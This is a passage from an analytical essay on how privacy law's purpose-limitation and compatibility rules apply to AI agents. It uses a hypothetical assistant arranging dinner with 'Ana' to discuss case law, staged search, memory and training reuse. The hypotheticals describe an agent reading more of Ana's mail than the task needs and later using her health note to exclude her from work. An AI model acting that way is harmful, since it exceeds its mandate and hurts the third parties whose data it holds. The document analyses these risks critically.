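Before software can check these rules, someone has to define what it means for an action to serve a purpose. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) observes that systems that control access by purpose usually treat the purpose as only a label. For example, if a doctor selects "treatment", the system releases the file but cannot verify that any treatment is involved.

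*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives a more meaningful definition, based on planning. Roughly, an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. The paper's example of a purpose restriction is HIPAA, the US health privacy law, under which hospital employees may use medical information only for certain purposes, such as treatment.

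They express this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action will lead from one situation to another, and a reward for good outcomes. A plan assigns an action to each situation, and the best plan has the highest expected reward. If the reward measures only how well the dinner suits Ana, the best plan shows which actions make sense for arranging the dinner.

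Tschantz and colleagues modify the standard model to exclude redundant actions, which contribute nothing to the result. Without that change, an assistant's best plan could include looking through Ana's holiday photographs between two useful searches, because the dinner would be equally good.

Their definition leads to an algorithm for automated auditing. An auditor could model the task, work out which actions would serve it, and compare them with the agent's activity log. This should catch aimless snooping, but a log that fits one purpose may also fit another. Reading all of Ana's messages about food is consistent with choosing a restaurant and with building a profile of her for a grocery company. The audit also depends on the model's probabilities, which somebody has to estimate.

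The 2015 framework adds a check that the user can achieve the purpose for which they accessed the data. An agent can use this check to decide what to look up first. The assistant should check the user's calendar before it looks up anything about Ana, because if the user is away all next week, the dinner can't happen and the assistant doesn't need information about her.

### The value of one more look-up

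The planning definition is much looser than the legal test. For example, suppose the assistant has found a free evening and is ready to book a popular pasta restaurant. It estimates a 70% chance that the dinner will suit Ana. Before each look-up, it estimates how likely the result is to change the booking and how many percentage points the change would add to that chance. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain. The figures below are invented.

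| Look-up | Chance that it changes the booking | Improvement if it does | Expected gain | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Ana's messages for remarks about what she can eat | 40% | 50 points | 20 points | 90% |
| Read what other people have written about her | 10% | 20 points | 2 points | 92% |
| Open her thread headed "Some news" | 5% | 20 points | 1 point | 93% |
| Read every other message that mentions her | 2% | 10 points | 0.2 points | 93.2% |

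The food search is the narrow part of step 2 in the dinner run, and it leads to the message about coeliac disease in step 3. The thread is the one in step 4 about her lost job. If the search reveals a dietary need, switching restaurants might raise the chance of success from 40% to 90%, the 50-point improvement in the first row.

Now suppose each look-up uses time and computing power equivalent to a loss of 0.1 points. An assistant that maximises success minus these losses would make all four look-ups, since even the last adds slightly more than 0.1 points. Under the planning definition, all four would also be for the purpose of arranging dinner, because the best plan includes them. Yet the first look-up provides 20 of the 23.2 points gained, and the other three expose nearly everything in the mailbox about Ana for the remaining 3.2.

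An agent of this kind can read too much without being curious or malicious. A standard result in decision theory is that free information cannot be expected to worsen the choices of someone who reasons correctly and can ignore it. The agent will therefore keep reading as long as the expected gain exceeds the points deducted for a look-up, and cheaper computing will lead it to read more. It would skip the last look-up if each one deducted 0.3 points, but would probably find several more worth making if the deduction fell to 0.01 points.

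The legal test is to decide what result would be good enough and then find the least intrusive way to achieve it. If a 90% chance is good enough for a dinner between friends, the assistant should stop after the first search. But if asking the user "Is there anything Ana can't eat?" would also raise the chance to 90%, even that narrow search is unnecessary under the CJEU's test, because the question is just as effective and doesn't open any of Ana's messages. The search is easier to justify if the user doesn't know.

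Stopping early can still be "just as effective" even though 90% is less than 93.2%, because a small loss of quality does not necessarily rule out an alternative. If it did, the railway could have argued that some customers prefer a letter addressed to "Madame", and Meta that personalised content keeps people more interested. The CJEU measured the alternatives against the service itself, and the difference that personalisation made to its quality did not make the data indispensable. The CJEU does require alternatives to be workable. Asking one question about food is workable, but a user who had to answer 15 questions would have been better off booking the table without help.

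The acceptable chance of failure also depends on the stakes. If Ana might have a severe nut allergy, 10% is far too high, and a further search could be justified. But the best source is Ana, who knows the answer and can decide how much to tell.

Developers could try to combine the two approaches by making the agent subtract points for intruding on privacy. With a penalty of 5 points for each look-up that opens messages, the food search would still have a net value of 14.9 points, and the other three would all have negative values. With a penalty of half a point, the assistant would also read other people's comments and the thread about her job. The result depends heavily on the penalty somebody chooses, and the user and Ana would probably choose different ones. The method also fails if the developer leaves out the option of asking, because the agent can only compare the options it has.

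### Searching in stages

Engineers may object that nobody knows what a task needs before looking. An assistant can't tell from the user's request, for example, that Ana has sent a message about coeliac disease. If it could open only the messages it already knew to be necessary, it would never open any.

The objection is not decisive, because the necessity of a search depends on what the agent knew beforehand and what other means it had, not on what a message turned out to contain. A doctor may order a blood test to rule out a disease, and a negative result does not show that the test was unnecessary. The CJEU's test concerns the choice of means, so an agent can apply it without predicting what it will find.

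The assistant can also search in stages, learning just enough at each one to decide whether to go further. Suppose the mailbox holds 20,000 messages and the user doesn't know what Ana eats. The assistant first requests metadata, such as senders and dates, and learns that Ana wrote 400 of the messages. It then searches only those 400 for terms such as "gluten", "allergic", "vegetarian" and "can't eat", and retrieves only the six sentences that match. One reads "I can't eat there any more", which could refer to her health, the prices or a quarrel with the owner, so the assistant opens that message in full. It has now read six sentences and one email, and has not seen the thread about her job.

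The mail software still has to search all 400 messages, which also counts as processing under the GDPR. But information the model never receives cannot influence its later choices, and will not appear in the record of its inputs or in a note about Ana.

Metadata can be revealing. A subject line such as "Biopsy results" discloses nearly as much as the message, and a series of emails to a divorce lawyer suggests that the sender is considering divorce, even if the emails are never opened. The first stage of a search should therefore return senders, dates and totals, and add subject lines only if those are not enough.

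The AEPD recommends cataloguing data with metadata, which would make staged search more precise. An organisation can label whole items, such as files and emails, or particular fields, such as the recipients of an email. For emails, minutes and recordings, which have no fixed format, the AEPD suggests labelling them automatically, extracting only the data that an agent's tasks require, and removing or anonymising unneeded personal data. A travel-booking agent could then retrieve a traveller's "dietary needs" without searching any correspondence. However, a program must first read everything to label it, including messages about illness and divorce. An organisation can control that program more tightly than an agent that chooses its own steps, but the labelling still needs its own purpose and limits.

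A narrow search would also miss a message from Ana such as "bread makes me ill", which contains none of the search terms. A search by meaning would probably find it, but would also return more sentences unrelated to food. If the narrow search finds nothing, the assistant could read all 400 messages or suggest that the user ask Ana. Asking her is usually better, because an empty search does not show that she can eat everything.

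Staging is less useful when the agent doesn't know what it is looking for. An agent trying to find out why a client is unhappy can't start from a short list of search terms, and may need to read a lot of correspondence. It can still begin with the most recent exchange and stop once it has an explanation. An agent that watches an inbox for anything important can use the sender to skip newsletters, but it has to open most of the other messages. In that case, it can limit the data it collects mainly by restricting what it extracts from each message and passes on.

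Each move to a wider stage is a good time for the agent to record why the narrower one was not enough. Since the controller has to prove that its processing was lawful, this record would be much better evidence than a list of the files opened. But an agent can give a plausible reason for almost any step, so a reviewer should also check the log to see whether the agent tried the narrower search.

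## When information collected for one purpose may serve another

Most of what an agent reads was recorded for some other purpose. Ana wrote the email that mentions coeliac disease long before anyone planned this dinner, and the user keeps a calendar to remember appointments. After the dinner, the assistant could also use its own notes for later tasks. Compatible use, the second half of purpose limitation, determines whether the information may serve these new purposes.

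The rule prohibits only incompatible uses. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party took this double negative as a sign that legislators wanted to leave controllers some flexibility. Data may prove useful in ways that neither the controller nor the data subject foresaw, and people's expectations can change over time.

### The five factors

A controller can skip the compatibility test if the data subject consents to the new purpose or if a suitable law authorises it. Otherwise, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the controller to consider five factors and any others that are relevant. The Working Party recommended a very similar list in 2013, and its explanations are still useful.

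The controller starts with the link between the original purpose and the new one. The Working Party looks at whether the original purpose already implied the new use, or whether the use is a logical next step. The further apart the purposes are, the harder the new use is to justify. The Working Party rejects comparing only the wording of the two purposes, because that would encourage controllers to write legalistic purposes that leave room for almost anything.

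Context also matters, especially the relationship between the controller and the data subject, because it shapes what a reasonable person in the data subject's position would expect. That expectation depends partly on whether the person had to provide the data or could easily have gone elsewhere. People also expect stricter confidentiality from some services, and the Working Party's examples include email services and diaries. Reusing information is therefore harder to justify when an agent gets it from a mailbox or a calendar.

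The more sensitive the data, the fewer new uses are compatible with the purpose it was collected for. This applies to special category data, and the Working Party also mentions location data and communications. The Working Party does not rule out reusing highly sensitive data if the new use respects people's reasonable expectations.

Reusing information for another purpose can have good or bad consequences. They include decisions by other organisations, discrimination, and the distress of losing control over personal information. Reuse is harder for the controller to justify when the consequences are uncertain or when there is a less harmful way to reach the same goal.

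Finally, safeguards can compensate for weaknesses elsewhere. A controller might replace names with codes, give people more information or let them object. It might also prevent anyone from using the data to make decisions about the people concerned, which the Working Party calls "functional separation". If the purpose has changed, the controller must at least specify the new one.

The Working Party illustrates the range of cases with a retailer that delivers organic vegetable boxes. The retailer can use a customer's address for each weekly delivery without any analysis. Sending the customer offers for dairy products and passing the customer's details to a new organic butcher nearby both need analysis, and the conclusions might well differ. Secretly giving larger discounts to people with Windows computers than to people with Apple computers is very likely incompatible with the original purpose.

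None of the factors has a fixed weight, so two assessors can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a new use is compatible. They may also disagree about the legal basis a compatible use requires. The Working Party insisted that a compatible use also needs a legal basis, while under recital 50 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, the legal basis that allowed the original collection is enough.

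### Digi's forgotten database

The main judgment on the test concerns Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but kept the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who looks for security flaws in order to report them, gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection regulator.

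The regulator, NAIH (2020), found that Digi had breached purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule that a controller may keep identifiable data only as long as its purposes require. Digi had kept the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose. NAIH fined it 100 million forints, or about €248,000. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the Court of Justice whether a company may store lawfully collected data in a second database.

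In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the CJEU defined "further" processing as anything a controller does with data after collecting it, whatever the purpose. Digi's copying of customer records was therefore further processing. But the Court needed to consider compatibility only if the new purpose differed from the original one. Digi argued that it did not, because the copy was meant to guarantee access to subscribers' data until the company had corrected errors. The Court instead relied on the Budapest court's account, in which Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts and copied it to run tests and correct errors.

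The CJEU then explained that all five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the further processing, and that they prevent uses that depart from people's legitimate expectations. Digi's repair had such a link, because errors in the database could disrupt the service that customers were paying for. The Court had no indication that the data was sensitive or that the testing itself had harmed anyone, but it left the Budapest court to check this.

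Digi had a separate duty to delete the copy once it had finished the tests and corrected the errors. It explained that it had overlooked the database, but the CJEU considered this irrelevant to whether Digi had kept the data too long.

Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that in March 2023 the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage. The regulator then reduced the fine to 80 million forints. The Budapest court also considered that meeting even one of the five factors might be enough. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's instruction to take all five into account, or with the Working Party's view that they apply cumulatively.

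Agents make working copies all the time, for example when they load a customer file to see why a booking failed. Under *Digi*, a copy that helps deliver the service will often pass the compatibility test, but it can become unlawful if nobody deletes it afterwards. The judgment gives less support to reusing data for the benefit of somebody other than the people it describes, because Digi's customers had a contract with the company and needed the repair.

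### When a law authorises the new purpose

The CJEU's *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023) concerned a proposed use of data much further from its original purpose. Norra Stockholm Bygg, a Swedish construction company known as Fastec, had built an office building for Nycander, and the two disagreed about how many hours Fastec's staff had worked. Swedish tax law required an electronic register of everyone on the site, mainly to reduce undeclared work. Nycander wanted the register as evidence. Fastec objected that disclosing it to a court was inconsistent with the purpose of tax inspection.

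The Court agreed that the purpose was different and noted that the workers had not consented. But Article 6(4) allows a new purpose, even an incompatible one, if it is based on a law that is necessary and proportionate for one of several listed objectives, including protecting judicial proceedings and enforcing civil claims. The Swedish rules on producing evidence could qualify as such a law.

This did not entitle Nycander to the whole register. Under Swedish case law, courts weighed the relevance of the evidence against the other party's interest in withholding it, and in principle did not consider the workers' interests. The CJEU held that the national court must also consider those interests, and whether less intrusive evidence, such as testimony from selected witnesses, would be enough. If the register proves necessary, the court can replace names with codes, or forbid the parties to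 use the data for anything except evidence.

A company's lawyers might tell an agent to search the staff mailbox for evidence against a supplier. Neither their instruction nor the company's policy is a law, so unless a legal rule authorises the search, the company would have to show that it is compatible with the purpose for which the emails were collected. If a court orders the company to produce documents, the agent can help find them, but the order does not justify keeping anything else the agent finds for use in a later dispute.

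### The British list and California's expectations

The UK now has a separate provision on changes of purpose. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Article 8A into the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*. It keeps nearly the same five factors but adds a list of uses that count as compatible without weighing them:

- uses to which the data subject has consented, if the new purpose is specified, explicit and legitimate;
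- scientific or historical research, archiving in the public interest and statistics, with the required safeguards;
- ensuring or demonstrating that processing complies with the data protection principles;
- uses that meet a condition in an annex to the law;
- uses that an enactment or rule of law authorises and that are necessary for certain public objectives.

Ministers can add cases to the annex with Parliament's approval, but only where the processing is necessary for one of those public objectives. They could not add product improvement just because companies would find it convenient. The item on compliance lets an organisation examine an agent's activity log to see whether the agent read too much, but it would not cover using the same log to make the agent better at selling holidays.

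Article 8A is stricter if the controller originally relied on consent. The controller then cannot use the five factors or the research category. It needs new consent unless the new use serves compliance. It may rely on the annex or on legal authorisation instead, but only if it cannot reasonably be expected to obtain consent.

This rule may protect the user better than it protects Ana. If a provider collected the user's calendar with the user's consent, it cannot rely on the five factors to argue that a new use is compatible. Ana never consented to anything, so the provider must have collected her messages on some other basis, and it can still make that argument about her data.

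California relies more heavily on expectations. Under section 7002 of the California Consumer Privacy Act regulations, even the original purpose for collecting data must match the reasonable expectations of the consumers it comes from. Those expectations depend on factors such as the consumers' relationship with the business, the type of data and the clarity of the business's disclosures. A business may also use the data for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Under the regulations, repairing errors in a service, which is close to what happened in *Digi*, is strongly linked to providing that service, while developing an unrelated facial recognition service is weakly linked to providing cloud storage. A business needs consent for purposes that fail these tests.

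In the EU, people's expectations are one of several considerations and matter mainly when information is reused. A European company that plainly states a surprising purpose may satisfy the duty to specify it, but a Californian company must also show that people would expect that purpose. For an agent, the difference is greatest with third parties such as Ana, who has seen no disclosure and has no relationship with the provider. She therefore has little reason to expect the provider's software to read her messages.

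### Is reading a mailbox collection or further use?

Applying the test to an agent first requires deciding when collection took place. Suppose the user works for a consulting firm, Ana is a client, and the firm runs both the mailbox and the assistant. The firm collected Ana's email when it arrived. Under *Digi*, everything the firm does with it afterwards is further processing, including the assistant's search. The firm doesn't need the compatibility test if the assistant opens the email to answer it, because the purpose is unchanged, but it probably does if the assistant opens the email to arrange a dinner.

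A consumer assistant is different because the provider may be receiving Ana's email for the first time when a user connects a private mailbox. If the provider is a controller, this looks like new collection, so the provider must have its own specified purpose and legal basis, and must tell Ana about the processing unless an exception applies. But it has no earlier purpose to compare with using the email for the dinner. The user had the email for another reason but may be exempt from the GDPR as a private individual, so possibly nobody has to ask whether using it for the dinner is compatible with the reason Ana wrote.

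If the processing counts as further use, the firm may be able to rely on its existing legal basis, but it must take into account how and why the data was first collected. If it counts as new collection, that history matters much less, but the firm must justify the processing from the beginning.

*Norra Stockholm Bygg* suggests that the purpose for which data was collected can still matter after the data passes to someone else. Entral kept the staff register on Fastec's behalf, and Nycander wanted it produced in court. The CJEU still compared this proposed use with the register's original purpose, tax inspection. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends, because the case concerned a court order under national law, not a private company that loads a mailbox at a user's request.

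The two laws are also worded differently. Article 6(4) of the GDPR refers to the purpose for which the data "have been collected", without specifying by whom. Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* refers to the purpose for which "the controller collected the data". The British wording makes it easier to argue that a new controller is limited by its own purpose in collecting the data, not by an earlier controller's.

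Saving a note about the email or training a model on it after the assistant has loaded it is further processing, whatever the answer for the first reading. In the three reuses below, Ana is a client of the consulting firm, so the test applies from the start.

### An old email, read for the dinner

Two years ago the firm invited Ana to a workshop. She replied that she had coeliac disease and would need a gluten-free lunch. The assistant now finds that message while choosing a restaurant.

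The two purposes are closely linked, since both are about giving Ana a meal that won't make her ill. She would probably expect a considerate contact at the firm to remember. The information is health data, which weighs against reuse, but reusing it would likely let her eat safely. The restaurant also doesn't need to learn her name or diagnosis. Most assessors would probably find the reuse compatible, though the firm would still need an exception to the ban on processing health data.

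If Ana had never mentioned lunch, but had written that complications of coeliac disease had kept her in hospital and that her report would be late, the diagnosis and the dinner would be the same, but assessors might disagree about why the firm received the information. One might say it was to manage the firm's relationship with a client, which includes taking her to a suitable restaurant. Another might say it was to decide whether to extend a deadline, which is unrelated to dinner.

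Both descriptions are accurate, but the purposes look closer under the broader one. The Working Party would ask what Ana could reasonably expect, but this does not fully settle the disagreement, because she might be touched that somebody remembered or embarrassed that an apology for a late report had come up again at dinner. The first assessor would emphasise the benefit to her health. The second would point out that the user can ask Ana what she can't eat, which counts against reuse because it is less intrusive.

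The second assessor seems to have the better argument, mainly because the assistant can easily ask her. If it had to order food for her within ten minutes and could not reach her, the first assessor's case would be much stronger. The outcome can therefore depend on circumstances unrelated to how the firm obtained the email.

The thread about Ana's lost job is easier to judge. Suppose she told her contact in confidence, and the assistant uses the news to choose a cheaper restaurant. That use has little to do with why she shared the news, and she might be humiliated if she learned the reason for the choice. A price limit set by the user would achieve the same result without using her news.

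### A diagnosis kept for later tasks

After the dinner, the assistant saves a note about Ana, as in step 6 of the original run. If the firm wants to keep the entry about coeliac disease for any future meal with her, two careful assessors could fill in the five factors for that entry quite differently.

| Factor | Reasons to find the use compatible | Reasons to find it incompatible |
|---|---|---|
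| Link | Both the dinner and later meals involve feeding Ana safely | The dinner is over and nobody has planned another meal |
| Context | Hosts often remember what their guests can't eat | Ana told one contact, while the note is available for every later task |
| Nature of the data | "Needs gluten-free food" would be enough, without the diagnosis | Even the shorter note reveals something about her health |
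| Consequences | Forgetting could make her ill | A later task could use the note to her disadvantage |
| Safeguards | The firm can restrict the note to meals and give it an expiry date | The restriction works only if the software enforces it |

The assessors disagree partly because they imagine different future uses of the note. The first imagines another dinner, and the second imagines an agent that consults the note whenever Ana's name comes up. The firm can reduce the disagreement by deciding what kind of memory it is building. If the agent keeps a record of guests' dietary needs and can open it only when ordering food, the firm can compare that purpose with the purpose of the original note. A general memory of "useful facts about clients" has no clear purpose, so the firm cannot show that it is compatible with the original one.

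A general memory also lets the purpose of information change gradually, which might be called purpose drift. Suppose the assistant uses the note in May to order Ana's lunch at a meeting, and in July to find her a hotel with a suitable breakfast. In September, a manager asks which outside consultants to invite on a two-week visit to a remote site, and the assistant leaves Ana out because gluten-free food would be hard to arrange there. Each use resembles the one before it, but Ana has now lost work because of a fact that was earlier used to make sure she could eat.

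The legal test guards against this because it compares each new use with the purpose of the original collection, not with the most recent use. The September request fails badly because the link is remote, the data concerns health and the consequence is exclusion. But the assistant can make the comparison only if it still knows where the fact came from. A note that reads only "Ana is coeliac" omits the workshop, the late report and the dinner. Each stored fact therefore needs its source, its date and the purpose for which the firm obtained it. An agent that summarises its notes to save space may well discard those details.

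Storage limitation also applies. In *Digi*, the CJEU required the company to be able to show that it kept data only as long as its purposes required. Keeping data because it may come in handy hardly meets that standard. If nobody has specified a continuing purpose, the assistant should delete the note after the dinner. Failing to do so through an oversight would not excuse the firm, just as it did not excuse Digi.

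The AEPD recommends dividing an agent's memory into compartments by processing activity, by case and by user. Separation by processing activity keeps notes the agent took while arranging meals from being used in hiring decisions. Separation by case keeps what the agent learned while handling one client's complaint from being used in the next client's. Separation by user keeps what one user told the agent from being used in its work for a colleague.

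Separating information by user does little to protect Ana if the same user makes the unwelcome request, because the note about her is in that user's compartment. The boundary between activities would have to prevent the September use, which requires the software to distinguish choosing consultants from booking meals, even when both requests arrive in the same conversation.

Narrow compartments are also inconvenient. If the firm treats every dinner as a separate case, the assistant will have to find out what Ana can eat each time, and it may search the mailbox for the answer. A small, well-labelled record could expose less of her correspondence than repeated searches. The AEPD's other measures include strict retention periods, filtering the user's memory and switching off memory storage. The firm still has to decide whether "entertaining clients" is one purpose or several before it can use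 compartments to put that decision into effect.

### The record of the run as training data

The assistant's supplier now asks for the complete record of the dinner run, including Ana's emails, to train future models. *Digi* seems to support this request, since a company that may copy customer data to repair a service could arguably also use the data to improve one.

The answer depends on how close the improvement is to the original service. If the assistant booked the table for the wrong Thursday, examining the run to find the mistake is very similar to Digi's repair, because it has a definite end and helps the firm that paid for the service. Training a future model is much less closely connected to the original service. It serves the supplier's other customers, may be useful for products that do not yet exist, and has no obvious point at which the supplier has finished with the data. The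 CJEU asked for a specific link, but "making the model better" would connect training to almost any data.

Ana's expectations count heavily against the supplier. She has not read the supplier's terms, even if the firm has. She emailed a person at a consulting firm, and the Working Party associates email with stricter confidentiality. Ireland's regulator has challenged a platform's use of public posts for training, and using private correspondence is harder to defend. The consequences are also uncertain. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and removing one person's information from a trained model is much harder than deleting a note.

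Two assessors could still disagree after the supplier adds safeguards. Suppose the supplier deletes the text of the emails and keeps only the sequence of actions: the assistant checked a calendar, searched by sender and keyword, read one message and booked a table. This is a good example of functional separation, because nobody could use the remaining record to make a decision about Ana. If no one can reasonably identify her from the record, it is no longer personal data. One assessor would accept the training with these safeguards.

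A more sceptical assessor would ask how reliably the supplier can clean millions of records. Emails contain nicknames, job titles and family details, and a search term such as "Ana gluten" is itself revealing. The Working Party warned in 2013 that full anonymisation was getting harder as other sources of information multiplied, and that people may think data is anonymous when a motivated outsider could still identify someone. This assessor might allow training on action sequences but not on anything people wrote. The disagreement is about how well the cleaning works, and the supplier could help resolve it with tests.

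The supplier may already hold the record in the logs it keeps to trace errors. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that such logs can become a form of surveillance, and that others with access may use them for new purposes. Its suggestions include limiting access by role and setting different retention rules for routine interactions and for evidence that regulators may need. Keeping the training team out of the security team's logs prevents the supplier from accidentally using them for training.

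It could instead describe training as scientific research or statistics, both of which the GDPR already favours. The Working Party accepted that statistical purposes can be commercial, as with market research, but did not consider the provision a general permission. Under the earlier Directive, the controller still had to assess all the circumstances and adopt safeguards that typically ruled out using the data for decisions about individuals.

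### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed amending Article 5(1)(b), which could make it easier to reuse data for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest. At present, further processing for these purposes shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the initial purposes, subject to the safeguards in Article 89. *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, compares this with the proposed wording, under which such processing shall "be considered to be compatible", "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". The safeguards would remain, but the controller would not have to apply the five factors in Article 6(4).

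This would mostly give certainty to a hospital that wants to study old patient records. The effect on AI suppliers depends on what counts as research. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the Commission's broad definition of research could let large-scale commercial activities, including AI development, use rules designed for science in the public interest. EDRi also opposes any reopening of purpose limitation.

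National governments worked on both parts of the proposal in the Council. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, made research status depend on objective characteristics of the work and not just on the controller's declaration. Another Council draft restored a reference to Article 6(4) but made clear that scientific research would need no additional compatibility test. It also proposed defining research by principles such as independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. A supplier that trains on customers' runs to improve its own product and publishes nothing would struggle to meet that definition.

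In separate provisions, the Commission wants the GDPR to state explicitly that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, an opinion on the Omnibus considered this unnecessary because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, had already accepted the point. A legal basis would not in itself make training compatible with arranging a dinner, at least if one follows the Working Party in treating legal basis and compatibility as separate requirements.

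According to White, the governments' October position includes safeguards for using sensitive data in training and clarifications about the legal basis. But Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), describes the position as weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training.

Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its position, which it had not done when the governments announced theirs. The *Ranking* from noyb analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the package. LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) reports that on 19 November a coalition of civil society groups was still appealing to legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. For now, a supplier that wants to use Ana's emails for training has to justify the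 change of purpose under the existing wording of Article 5(1)(b).

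## Who sets the purpose, and the people who never agreed

The controller is responsible for purpose limitation, and is easy to identify when one company writes a program and runs it on its own customers' records. The dinner, by contrast, may involve a user, an employer, the assistant's provider, a language model company, a search engine and a restaurant, and possibly none of them decided that the assistant should look Ana up on the web. If a supplier wants to train on Ana's emails, it has chosen that purpose and has to justify it itself.

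### Roles when a company deploys an agent

To allocate roles, the AEPD first asks how the organisation would deal with the same outside companies if it did the work without agents, then considers any extra processing the agent's components cause. An agent that runs entirely on the organisation's own computers needs no further analysis, but most agents use outside services. The table applies this approach to the consulting firm that has Ana as a client.

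| Participant | Part in the dinner run | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| The consulting firm | Chooses the assistant, connects the mailbox and lets staff use it to entertain clients | Controller |
| The employee | Types the request as part of the job | None of their own, because they act for the firm |
| The assistant's supplier | Runs the agent as a service and handles Ana's emails for the firm | Processor |
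| The language model company | Receives the text of the emails and returns the next step | Processor |
| A listings site | Supplies opening hours without learning who asked | None |
| The restaurant | Takes the booking and the request for gluten-free food | Separate controller |
| The supplier again, if it trains on the run | Uses the record for its own products | Controller for the training |

Small changes in how a service works can change its role under data protection law. A translation service has no role if it receives no personal data and cannot link the text to a user. If it saves the user's earlier requests to continue from them, the AEPD would call it a processor. A search company is harder to classify. It receives Ana's name in a query, which suggests it is a processor, but if it keeps queries for its own advertising, it is probably a controller for that use.

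The AEPD expects the controller to document where the data goes and to identify the role of every service involved. This is difficult when an agent finds new services during a run, so the controller may need to configure in advance which services the agent can contact. Agents can also create legal relationships by themselves. For example, an agent opening a restaurant review might click "accept" on a banner and so consent to profiling on the user's behalf. The AEPD does not want agents to give consent automatically without some control.

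This scheme assumes that the firm makes the decisions. The law firm Bristows asks whether, when the agent itself decides purposes and means, the controller is the developer who designed its functions and safeguards or the organisation that set the task. It observes that regulators and courts tend to choose the party best placed to protect people. That is often the developer, who can change the product for everyone. But the GDPR regulates data processing, not the making of tools, so a developer that never handles the data does not easily fit the role of controller.

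Bristows suggests joint control, which would give developers, deployers and intermediaries a share of the responsibility, though it jokes that this also avoids answering who the controller is. The UK regulator has not answered that either. According to Rijo, it used its autumn call for evidence to ask who counts as controller.

### The user at home

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a natural person's processing "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18 explains that such an activity has no connection with professional or commercial activity and can include writing letters and keeping addresses. A user arranging dinner with a friend is engaged in a similar activity.

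The exemption does not extend to the provider, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household activities. The recital does not determine whether a provider is a controller or a processor. A processor must keep data secure and follow instructions, but the controller must specify the purpose and inform the people concerned. If the provider were only a processor for an exempt user, nobody would owe Ana the controller's duties.

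That gap is a reason to want the provider to be a controller, but whether it is one depends on the facts. The provider usually decides which tools the assistant has, how it searches and how long it remembers, while the user decides to have dinner with Ana. For comparison, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) say that a contractor collecting web pages for a developer to train AI models may be a processor if it follows documented instructions, in particular about the sources and categories of data. A user who asks an assistant to "Arrange dinner with Ana" specifies neither the sources nor the categories.

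By that comparison, the provider is probably a controller, at least for choosing what to read. The provider could reply that the user chose the source by connecting the mailbox. This argument is stronger for an assistant that asks for a particular folder each time than for one that requests the whole account at installation. The AEPD's February guidance does not settle the matter because it leaves home use aside, noting only that such use may also have regulatory implications.

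### What the AEPD tells users

Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported on 27 October that the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, was urging users not to give agents permanent authorisation. The AEPD's guide, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, has ten recommendations and starts with five questions for users to consider before delegating anything: what the assistant sees, what it remembers, how far it may act on their behalf, where their data goes and whether other people are affected.

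One of the AEPD's examples closely resembles the request for dinner with Ana. The AEPD warns that telling an agent to "organise the dinner" amounts to giving it carte blanche, because an agent can divide a goal into steps and decide how to carry them out. Users should also tell it whom it may write to, how much it may spend, what it must not touch and when it must stop and ask. If the service allows it, they should connect one folder or calendar instead of the whole account. If it doesn't, they should consider whether the task justifies connecting the service at all.

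The AEPD also warns users that they may be responsible for actions they allow an agent to take. It recommends that they require confirmation before the agent sends, shares, deletes, pays or accepts terms, and avoid "always allow" unless it is really necessary. In *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, Hennis (2026) writes that employees should use only the assistants their organisation has authorised and should not connect work email to a personal AI account.

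This advice is sensible, but it protects Ana only weakly. The user has to anticipate the agent's steps, find the right settings and care enough about someone else's privacy to accept a less convenient assistant. The AEPD's own February guidance lists shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor as one of the threats agents pose. The October guide partly meets this concern by listing what providers should offer. Hennis reports that the list includes understandable permissions, an activity history, an immediate stop and a simple way to exercise data protection rights.

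### Can an agent give itself a new purpose?

The assistant may derive the sub-goal "find out what Ana likes" from "somewhere she will like", and then derive "search the web for Ana" from that sub-goal. The user typed neither. Regulators and their critics disagree about how to describe what an agent has done when it does this.

The ICO's list of new risks includes overly broad purposes and agents that process more personal information than their instructions or aims require. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) adds that, in the ICO's view, an agent might act in unexpected ways even while following its instructions. The search for Ana fits that description because the agent followed a harmless request, yet her profiles are now being used in a way nobody had considered.

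Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this misdescribes the technology. They compared eleven official and academic frameworks with the documentation of six developers, and they object to language that attributes human reasoning to software. They say an agent's purpose is "strictly bound by the system prompt and the specific API tools" it can use. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the tools connect the model to other software. In their view, if an agent reads more than it needs, a developer has failed to restrict its access or to sandbox it (run it in a closed environment), and the agent has not widened its purpose.

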